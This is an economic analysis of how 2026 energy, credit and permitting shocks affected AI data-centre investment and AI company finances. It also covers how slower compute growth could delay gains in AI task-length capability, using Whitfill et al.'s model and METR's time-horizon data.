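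The Gulf's money may have mattered more than its data centres. Gulf investors had reportedly promised AI companies about $300 billion, and the sovereign wealth funds behind much of it depend on oil and gas income. In March both Saudi Arabia and the Emirates said they had no plans to change their investments. Epoch AI estimated Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with worldwide AI capital spending that might soon exceed $1 trillion. It concluded that a long closure probably wouldn't derail the build-out unless the war escalated or caused a severe downturn.

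### Spending plans before and after the closure

The tech giants published spending forecasts a month before the war and again five months into it, so comparing the two sets is a simple check on that prediction. The table gives Fitzgerald's compilation of these forecasts for calendar 2026, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's January figure is his estimate.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
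| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

All four companies raised their spending plans between January and July. Memory had become far more expensive, so part of the increase probably covered higher prices rather than more construction. But physical measures rose too. The compute sold each quarter kept doubling about every nine months through the middle of 2026. The property company CBRE found record data-centre construction in the first half of the year (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). Capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 gigawatts, and only 1.4% of it, or about 150 megawatts, was vacant. That is less than a sixth of the capacity of Amazon's site in New Carlisle.

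These results fit the prediction that the war would do little harm to AI. They are a weak test of what an energy shortage would do, because the United States never ran short of gas. The totals also can't show how many projects companies cancelled in Europe and Asia, or how much more companies would have spent without the war.

Fuel prices soared in the United States in the third quarter, months after the ceasefire began, and may have affected AI construction through inflation and interest rates. Central banks were raising rates in 2026. By the end of September, the American government was paying more than 5% to borrow for ten years, according to 高's article on Morgan Stanley research, *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. Bond prices implied that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates almost four more times, though Morgan Stanley's economists expected only two increases. Fuel prices were not the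 only possible cause of higher rates, but if they contributed, the credit squeeze was partly a delayed effect of the energy shock.

### How far lending fell

Companies worldwide sold $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 and $23 billion in September, less than half of August's total. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI債務市場急凍* that AI companies sold no investment-grade bonds in the American market in September. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit, according to Mills (2026) in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*.

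Morgan Stanley called September a pause and attributed it to unusually early borrowing that year, political and regulatory resistance to new data centres, and higher interest rates, which forced developers to renegotiate project terms. The bank earns fees from bond sales, so it has an interest in optimism, but the borrowing figures are consistent with its first reason. By the end of September companies had sold $466 billion of AI debt in 2026, more than twice the $216 billion sold in all of 2025. Six tech giants, including Oracle and SpaceX, had raised about $254 billion of the 2026 total, mostly in the first half of the year.

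The list of September's borrowers also supports Morgan Stanley's view. In a credit crunch, lenders usually turn away the weakest borrowers first. Yet SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor rated below investment grade, sold about $10 billion of bonds that month, more than 40% of the total. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, borrowed about $500 million. Amazon raised £4.25 billion in Britain. The tech giants mostly stayed out of the American market, but they had plenty of cash from earlier bond sales and good reason to wait for better terms.

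Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to recover in the last quarter, but not to the pace of the first half. In June it had forecast that AI debt would exceed $570 billion in 2026, according to California Telegraph's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. At the end of September, companies still needed to sell another $104 billion to reach that total, or about $35 billion a month. That is one and a half times September's sales but less than a third of June's, so the yearly forecast could be met even if lending stayed well below its peak.

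By late November the forecast looked about right. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives one market estimate for the year, and a broader Federal Reserve measure had already passed $680 billion by October. These totals count different kinds of debt, so subtracting Morgan Stanley's $466 billion from either would not show how much companies borrowed in the autumn. But lenders had clearly kept buying bonds. Ehsan (2026) reported in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* that sales of corporate bonds of all kinds had broken their pandemic-era record by 27 October. In December Schmedders wrote that the volume of new debt had pushed bond prices down, which means buyers were still lending but wanted better terms.

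### CoreWeave and Oracle under pressure

CoreWeave's bonds showed the change in lenders' attitudes most clearly. One five-year bond lost 16% of its price between July and October, so a new buyer would earn 15% a year instead of 10%. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes a report in The Economist that the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years.

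The bond's yield leads to a similar number. CoreWeave's bond paid about 10 percentage points more than government debt. If a default would cost lenders 60% of their money, a common assumption, then 10 points a year compensates them for a yearly chance of default of 0.10 / 0.60, or 16.7%. The chance of at least one default in five years is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.167)⁵ ≈ 0.60

Lenders probably expected fewer defaults than this, since part of the extra interest compensates them for taking on risk. The bond was also unsecured, so its holders had no claim on particular chips or contracts. CoreWeave buys many of its chips with secured loans, which should cost less, so it did not necessarily have to pay 15% for its next data centre.

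CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%, then partly recovered after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended the company. They still lost almost a quarter of their value that week, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter article *AI*, which draws on the Financial Times and the New York Times. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price moves irrational. The company had $72 billion of liabilities and was operating 51 data centres.

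Oracle's trouble with Project Jupiter, its planned campus in New Mexico, began with a permit. About 20 banks had agreed in 2025 to lend some $18 billion for the project. Local people had opposed it since at least that year, and in the summer of 2026 the state's land commissioner rejected part of the plans. On 24 September news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which reserved its right to delay payments because of events outside its control. The notice did not cancel the lease (Peck 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*).

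Oracle was already the weakest of the tech giants. S&P had cut the company's rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and Oracle's shares had lost 30% since January. After the notice, its bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. Long-term bonds fall sharply when interest rates rise, so that price did not necessarily mean Oracle was close to default. A bond paying 6% for 29 years drops to about 78 cents if buyers start to demand 8%.

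In September traders quoted the Project Jupiter loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. At 90 cents, the banks would lose $1.8 billion if they sold all $18 billion of the loans. 吳 reports that Santander, Jefferies and other banks had trouble selling them because of construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and doubts about the site's power supply. Banks often sell most of a large loan to other investors so that they can lend again. If they can't, they have less to lend to other data centres, so a refused permit in New Mexico can make it harder for a developer in Ohio to borrow.

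### Permits, power and money

At least 47 large American data-centre projects had run into serious trouble by mid-October, according to figures from RegLayer, a regulatory data company, reported by the Financial Times. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, says that all 47 had "fallen through", but the count includes projects that were only late. Parekh describes them as delayed, withdrawn or blocked and gives no breakdown by cause, so the count can't show how many failed for lack of money.

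Relae, a climate consultancy, does separate some of the causes. It found that community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally refused seven of them and blocked another four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). The 16 projects represented about $64 billion of planned investment.

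So governments stopped at least 11 of the 16, and lack of money could have been the main reason for at most five. But Relae counts only projects that faced local opposition, so its data would omit a developer that quietly gave up because no bank would lend. The data also can't show whether expensive credit led a developer to withdraw instead of fighting for a permit. The number of projects nationwide that failed for lack of money remains unknown.

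The timing suggests that credit was not the main cause of the year's disruption. Between January and March, when AI companies could still borrow easily, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*). In July, before the worst of the squeeze, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be late.

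The autumn's best-known cases had several causes.

| Company or project | What happened | Main reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Oracle reserved the right to delay payments, and banks struggled to sell the loans | Refused permit and uncertain power, then Oracle's debts |
| Nscale's site in Loughton, England | Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main tenant | No grid power expected until the 2030s |
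| Firmus, an AI cloud company backed by Nvidia | Shelved a share listing that sought a value above $30 billion | Investors' doubts |
| SB Energy, a developer controlled by SoftBank | Put a share listing at a value of $50 billion on hold | Investors' doubts |
| CoreWeave | Bond yield rose above 15% | Lenders' doubts about its debts |

In these examples, problems with permits and power delayed physical sites, while lack of confidence mainly hurt companies trying to raise money for future ones. SB Energy had not finished any data centres, but it needed $174 billion to deliver what it had promised, mostly to OpenAI. Nebius, a neocloud, had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needed for 5 gigawatts, so it still had about $200 billion to raise. Together the two companies still needed about half as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Nscale had about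 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for almost 500,000.

Delays can also make financing scarcer. Nscale has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic can leave if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Nscale's lenders therefore have to judge both whether Anthropic can pay and whether the site will open on time. Morgan Stanley found that the extra interest on bonds secured on data centres depended mostly on construction risks, such as late permits, missing power and uncertain leases. Bonds backed by finished data centres were less affected.

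Some of the cancelled projects would never have opened anyway. In October, analysts at Bernstein thought that only about 35% of planned American capacity was credible. If they are right, a cancelled project would probably have failed for some other reason, and the headline totals overstate how much compute the country lost.

Opposition to data centres was still growing in November. Voters in dozens of American cities approved limits or bans on them in the midterm elections, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). A recovery in lending would not lift these restrictions, and it might lead to more disputes because developers with money would look for more sites.

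### The companies that kept building

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That averages $70 billion a month, so they kept building at full speed in September even though they sold no AI bonds in the American investment-grade market that month. By Fitzgerald's count, they had spent over $515 billion since January. Their forecasts for the year imply another $205–225 billion in the last quarter, so growth would pause, though companies often revise such forecasts. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) found that the tech giants were still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites in late October despite new state restrictions.

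Nvidia's results were stronger still, with revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That was about double the revenue of a year earlier, and data centres supplied $108 billion of it, or about 93%. The quarter included September, so the collapse in new AI debt did not stop customers from taking delivery of chips. But many of them had ordered and arranged payment months before, so these sales are weak evidence of how many chips they ordered in the autumn.

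Planned spending for 2027 also rose. Morgan Stanley expected six tech giants to invest about $1.4 trillion that year, while most analysts expected $1–1.1 trillion. It thought interest rates had little effect on the four strongest companies' investment decisions, because they expected to earn much more on their investments than they paid to borrow. Their cash equaled 132% of their debt. Rates may matter little to their decisions in a good year, but the bank also thought the wider economy was the biggest threat to the bond market before the end of 2026.

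### Ratings and share prices

Rating agencies became less comfortable with this spending. At the end of October, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (Estrada, 2026) treated the decision as a warning about the whole boom. S&P thought Meta had fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from AI, and could not tell when new revenue would exceed the rising costs. It kept Meta's rating at AA-, the fourth-highest grade, but might cut it within two years.

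Even so, S&P expected Meta to invest $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P was worried because it expected Meta to borrow to keep building, raising its debts from about a tenth of its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than a full year's earnings in 2027.

Share prices fell over the same months. By 20 October the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, had dropped back to its mid-May level. Alphabet's record one-day fall came on 29 October. Schmedders reports that the companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November. AI shares then rallied at the end of November.

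The $4.2 trillion loss was almost six times what the four largest builders planned to invest in 2026, but little of it came out of construction budgets. It mattered more to companies that had not yet gone public, such as Firmus and SB Energy, which had been counting on listings. A few good weeks at the end of November would not necessarily bring their investors back.

### When the effects would appear

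Strong growth in the wider economy helped AI companies through the year. The government's revised estimate put American output growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of the upward revision to investment in AI. Customers' incomes were rising, and the advertising sales that pay for much of Google's and Meta's construction were rising too. In a recession, these companies would have less cash just as lenders became more cautious, a combination that neither shock produced.

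The squeeze was also too short to test how long the tech giants could manage without lenders. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised about $132 billion in the American investment-grade market, equal to roughly a quarter of their capital spending. At that pace, a month shut out of that market would leave them about $15 billion short, which they could easily cover from savings. A full year would leave them $176 billion short, and they expect to borrow more to fund their 2027 spending plans. They could replace some of this by borrowing abroad, since the six largest borrowers had already raised about $72 billion in other currencies.

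Construction also responds slowly. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reported that most American projects due in 2027 were already under way by November, and that those planned for 2028 or later faced a greater risk from new regulation. Tighter credit also takes time to affect chip sales, because a developer usually needs money for land and buildings a year or more before it orders servers. If a developer could not borrow in September 2026 for a site due to open in 2028, the lost server order would not show up in chip sales until late 2027 at the earliest.

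## Whether customers would keep buying AI in a recession

Steady sales would protect much of the AI industry even if lenders withdrew. Developers could keep paying cloud companies for computing, and neoclouds could keep repaying their loans. If sales fell, developers would struggle to pay for chips already running as well as new ones.

Even healthy AI sales would not pay for construction at its present pace. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion on capital investments. Those four also sell AI, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But much of the money for construction comes from their older businesses, and a recession would affect the customers of those businesses too.

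### Why firms might automate in a recession

A recession could increase demand for AI, because firms look hardest for ways to save on wages when revenue is falling. Suppose a firm employs two clerks at $60,000 each, and AI costing $12,000 a year could do half of each clerk's work. The firm saves money only if it dismisses one clerk, which many managers avoid while business is good. In a recession, they may have to dismiss someone anyway. With AI, the remaining clerk can do both jobs, and the firm saves $48,000 a year.

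In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) looked for signs of such changes after the 2008–2009 recession. They used nearly all the job vacancies that American employers posted online in 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, and compared cities that lost many jobs in the recession with cities that lost few. Employers raised their skill requirements more in the hard-hit cities. The share of advertisements with an education requirement rose by about 5 percentage points more there, and the gap lasted at least until the end of 2015.

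Employers in the hard-hit cities also invested more in equipment, and firms that raised their requirements tended to invest more. The change was strongest in routine office jobs such as bookkeeping. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession sped up a shift toward machines and the skilled workers who use them.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2020) tracked employment in routine occupations, in which people carry out set procedures, such as clerical work and machine operation. These occupations shrank from about 58% of American employment in 1981 to 44% in 2011. Essentially all the losses came during recessions, and the jobs did not return in the recoveries. If automation caused the losses, employers did most of their automating in a few recession years.

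### What other researchers found

Rising skill requirements do not prove that employers bought new technology. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance studied similar advertisements and found that employers relaxed their requirements as unemployment fell between 2010 and 2014. An employer with 200 applicants can insist on a degree without changing how anyone works. Having more applicants to choose from can explain part of what Hershbein and Kahn found, but not why firms also bought more equipment.

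The pattern in routine jobs may be limited to the United States. Graetz and Michaels (2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 other rich countries between 1970 and 2011 and found that employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with many routine tasks or many robots. Also, many routine jobs are in factories and on building sites, which lay people off in any recession, whether or not they install new machines.

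Anzoategui, Comin, Gertler and Martinez (2019) tracked 26 production technologies in British and American industry after 1947 and found that firms adopted them more slowly in recessions than in good times. This is probably because new equipment costs money that firms lack in a slump. A lack of money should slow AI adoption less, since a firm can start with a monthly subscription and no new machinery, though it still has to spend staff time on reorganising the work.

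These studies make it plausible that a recession would leave firms more automated several years later. They don't establish that firms would spend more on technology in the first year, when AI companies would most need the money.

### What technology companies sold in earlier downturns

Suppliers' accounts are more direct evidence of what customers do in the first year. The table compares sales growth before and during three difficult periods. The figures come from the companies' accounts, except those for the American online advertising market, which come from the Interactive Advertising Bureau.

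| Period | Product | Growth before | Growth at the low point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | SAP's software licences | 6% | −28% |
| 2009 | Salesforce's online software | 44% | 21% |
| 2009 | All American online advertising | 11% | −3% |
| 2009 | Google's total revenue | 31% | 9% |
| April–June 2020 | Google's advertising | 10% | −8% |
| 2022 | Meta's total revenue | 37% | −1% |
| 2022–2023 | Amazon's cloud computing | 37% | 12% |

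SAP charged customers a large sum upfront, and in 2009 many of them put off buying. Salesforce charged a monthly fee per user, and its sales kept growing, though only half as fast. AI companies also charge in small amounts, which makes it easy for customers to try AI in a recession but just as easy to use less of it.

Amazon's cloud business is the closest comparison, because its customers pay mainly for the computing they use. When interest rates rose in 2022, customers shut down idle servers and moved work to cheaper ones. Quarterly revenue stopped growing, at $21.4 billion in both the last quarter of 2022 and the first of 2023. The United States was not in a recession then, so a recession could hurt sales more. But AI is a much newer business than the cloud was then, with more new customers to win.

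Start-ups are less dependable customers. Many build products on another company's models and pay for the computing with investors' money. In 2000, young internet companies similarly bought much of Yahoo's advertising. Many of those companies failed, and Yahoo's revenue fell by 35% in 2001. Global venture funding fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, and AI start-ups could lose their funding just as quickly.

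The advertising that funds Google's and Meta's construction is also easy to cut. A business can stop an online campaign in an afternoon, as travel companies did in the spring of 2020. Google's advertising revenue recovered within months and grew by 9% that year. In 2009, Google grew even though advertisers spent less in total, because they were moving from newspapers to the web. Google and Meta can't count on that shift again, since they already have so much of the market.

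The two companies sold about $490 billion of advertising in 2025. If that revenue fell 8% for a year, they would lose $39 billion. If they had planned for 15% growth, they would fall $113 billion, or 20%, short of the plan. That shortfall is about a third of the $330–350 billion they expect to invest in 2026. Most of it would come out of their profits, because a search engine costs about as much to run when advertisers pay less.

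### Anthropic's contracts and its customers' contracts

Anthropic entered the last months of 2026 with fast-growing sales and a lot of cash. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. Its operations still brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

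In November, two months after AI lending had slumped, Anthropic also raised $79.4 billion before fees on the stock market by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Sales by existing shareholders brought the total to a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The proceeds from the new shares would bring Anthropic's cash and short-term investments from $132 billion in September to about $211 billion.

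But Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are much firmer than its customers' commitments to it. Sacra counts $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, of which $70 billion is due within a year and $447.5 billion before 2031. By the end of September, customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future spending, less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026, in Fortune). About 80% of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use the models.

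Suppose a recession stopped Anthropic's growth, and revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030. Over those 17 quarters the company would take in about $288 billion. With its $211 billion of cash, it would have $499 billion, enough to cover the commitments and leave $52 billion for staff and other costs, or about $3 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent around $4.5 billion on those costs in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay and charitable charges. It would run short of cash before 2031 unless it borrowed, raised more from shareholders or renegotiated the commitments. If revenue fell by a third, it couldn't meet the commitments even if it spent nothing on staff and other costs.

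Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter, so zero growth is a harsh assumption. Growth in Amazon's cloud business slowed by about two-thirds in 2022 and 2023. The same slowdown would leave Anthropic growing by about 15% a quarter, or 75% a year. Anthropic could also drop one of its largest commitments. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but that either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

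Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than CoreWeave does on Microsoft. The top five provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and their share fell to 21% by the third quarter. However, in the first half of the year, customers bought nearly half of its services through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's online marketplaces. Those three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it, so in a slump they might favour their own models.

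Large companies would save little by giving up Anthropic's services. Half of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies, pay it at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these payments were less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. A company that has to cut its costs by a tenth will make most of those cuts in wages, offices and suppliers. Still, finance departments often tell every team to cut its budget by the same percentage, and a bill that has grown several-fold in a year is an obvious target.

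### OpenAI's dependence on investors

OpenAI has lower revenue than Anthropic and much larger losses. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The revenue gap is partly due to accounting, since Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI's sales forecasts have been unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company announced annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

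OpenAI's customers are more varied than Anthropic's. Businesses and consumers each supply about half of its revenue, and more than 100 million people or organisations pay for its products, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If all of them were consumers, they would be paying an average of about $17 a month. Households don't necessarily cancel something that cheap when money is tight. Netflix gained almost 3 million subscribers in 2009, a 31% increase, while American unemployment climbed to 10%. But OpenAI offers a free version, and a subscriber who has lost a job may decide it is good enough.

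Losing a fifth of its consumer revenue would cost OpenAI about $1 billion a quarter. That is small compared with its existing losses, so its survival in a recession would depend more on investors than on subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI used up $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026 and had over $73 billion in cash and securities. At that rate the money would last almost five years. But Sacra, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect a total outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. At that average of $56 billion a year, $73 billion would last about 16 months.

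In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had already secured $11 billion from investors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It had also put off a stock market listing until 2027. If a recession came first, OpenAI might have to sell shares when investors were least willing to buy them. It could then cut its planned spending, but would have less money to pay the companies building its data centres.

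### Customers who switch to cheaper models

Many businesses began to economise on AI in 2026 without a recession. In the spring, some technology companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a fad called "tokenmaxxing". By July they were worrying about the cost, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Vincent Gusdorf, who leads AI analysis at Moody's, said that bills had piled up and people had realised they needed to use the tools wisely.

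The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Sam Altman called the concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." The companies Bain surveyed could wait for returns in a growing economy, but in a recession they would probably drop projects that had not paid off and keep those that clearly reduced costs.

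Customers can often save money without using less AI. 卜 describes a test in which Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had AI build a web browser. The job cost just over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with Cursor's own model working alongside one from Anthropic. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, gives routine work to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and lets it call on an expensive Anthropic model when a task is too hard. Pylon, a customer-service company, received about $1.6 million of free usage from an AI supplier that wanted its business.

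Chinese developers stand to gain from this because they can charge less. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) reported a warning in June that customers' efforts to control costs could slow growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50% over the same period, after it cut prices and released new models. Competition between the two may therefore explain part of Anthropic's slowdown.

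So far, new use has more than made up for lower prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. The market also had plenty of room to grow, since fewer than one in five American firms told the Census Bureau at the end of 2025 that they used AI. The survey counts small and large firms equally, so it is a poor measure of spending, but new customers could replace some of the revenue lost if existing ones spend less.

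### When use grows and revenue falls

Revenue from AI is the number of tasks multiplied by the price per task, so the amount of work AI does and the money customers pay for it can move in opposite directions. The table shows how revenue would change over a year.

| Number of tasks | Price unchanged | Price falls by half | Price falls by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | −20% | −60% | −73% |
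| Doubles | +100% | No change | −33% |
| Grows fivefold | +400% | +150% | +67% |

At the pace Ramp recorded among American businesses, the price of a token would fall by two-thirds in a year. If the number of tokens per task stayed the same, customers would have to triple the number of tasks to keep revenue steady. They may well have done so in 2026. In a recession, firms might double their use of AI and still spend a third less on it, even though doubling would be a great deal of automation by historical standards.

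That outcome would help AI deployment but hurt the people who financed it. With better software, the same chips could do the extra work, but a developer with a take-or-pay contract would owe the same rent. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. If its revenue fell by a third while that spending stayed the same, it would take in about $1.15 per dollar spent, leaving about 15 cents for staff and all other costs.

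A developer in that position would try to renegotiate its contracts and would order little new capacity. If it got better terms, the loss would pass to the cloud company that owned the chips, and then to that company's lenders. A neocloud could go bankrupt even if its chips were busy around the clock, because its ability to repay its loans depends on the rent it receives, not on how much the chips are used.

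A fall in the number of tasks would be worse for deployment, because chips would stand idle. The number could fall if many customers went out of business, or if firms dropped AI projects faster than others started them. A marketing team that uses AI to write extra versions of its advertisements can stop the same day, and may have fewer advertisements to write in a recession, whereas a bank that has replaced half of its call-centre staff with AI can't easily stop paying for it.

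## How much a fall in investment would slow AI capability

AI models could keep improving for a while after construction slowed, because developers can move chips from serving customers to research and find methods that need less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which AI improves half as fast if compute grows half as fast. The result assumes that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, limits research. That assumption was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now that AI systems do a growing share of the research.

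### Why slower compute growth would mean slower progress

The model measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Developers' research compute also grew at a steady rate in those years.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon, Y, depends on the compute that goes into training a model, C, and on the quality of the algorithms, A:

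Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a developer can get the same result with half as much training compute. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which take compute too (E). For this step the model borrows an equation that economists apply to research in general:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The growth rate of A is steady only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

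growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. Together these give 0.89, so the horizon grows almost as fast as research compute. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold annual growth.

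Suppose the best AI models can complete 8-hour tasks half the time. Reaching the same success rate on 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, would require a 21-fold increase in task length, or 4.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 31 months. If compute growth halves and progress slows in proportion, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is about 61 months.

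If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would slow gradually. How quickly depends on β, which is poorly known. If β = 1, each doubling in the quality of algorithms halves the pace at which the same experiments improve them. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. In that case, with flat compute, they would improve 2.25-fold in the first year and 3.5-fold over two years, compared with 12-fold over two years at the earlier rate. The time horizon would lengthen 1.8-fold in those two years, compared with 11-fold on the old trend.

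The same reasoning weakens the case that efficiency would make up for lost investment. If β is 1 and experiments stop growing, two years of software progress would increase AI work only about 3.2-fold, instead of ninefold at today's rate.

### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes by nearly the same methods, so compute varies while the algorithms stay fixed. If the model is right, plotting the log of the horizon against the log of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope in both families.

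The researchers had 30 data points. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks with less care than METR usually takes. After they adjusted for each family's starting level on each benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The line flattened slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for their size and training them wasted some compute. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model, which improved the fit to 94.9%.

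This is decent evidence that more training compute lengthens time horizons at a predictable rate. The test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether better algorithms need more compute. That half of the model rests on the economic equation and on the fact that compute and time horizons both grew steadily. The shared growth is weak evidence, because many other things also grew steadily.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. A one-month horizon at 80% success would come seven years later than on the old trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has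 slowed.

The delay could be even longer. A curve with diminishing returns fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a straight line, at 97.2%. With that curve, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. OpenAI was planning to spend more every year, so these delays reflect slower growth in spending, and a crash would cause longer ones.

### How long the time horizon is now

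METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays experts to do most of them and records how long they take, then finds the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The best public models have therefore reached at least the top of the reliable range, but nobody can say precisely how far beyond it they are.

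The growth rate is better established. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days (six and a half months) since 2019 and 130.8 days (a little over four months) since 2023. At the faster pace, models would go from 16 hours to 167 hours in about 15 months. With half the compute growth, they would take 29 months. The same proportional slowdown causes a shorter delay when AI is improving faster.

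The Whitfill model does not easily explain the change of pace, because progress sped up without a matching jump in compute growth. Horizons have grown one and a half times as fast since 2023 as over the whole period, but the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing at a steady four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, a new type of model that works through a problem step by step before answering.

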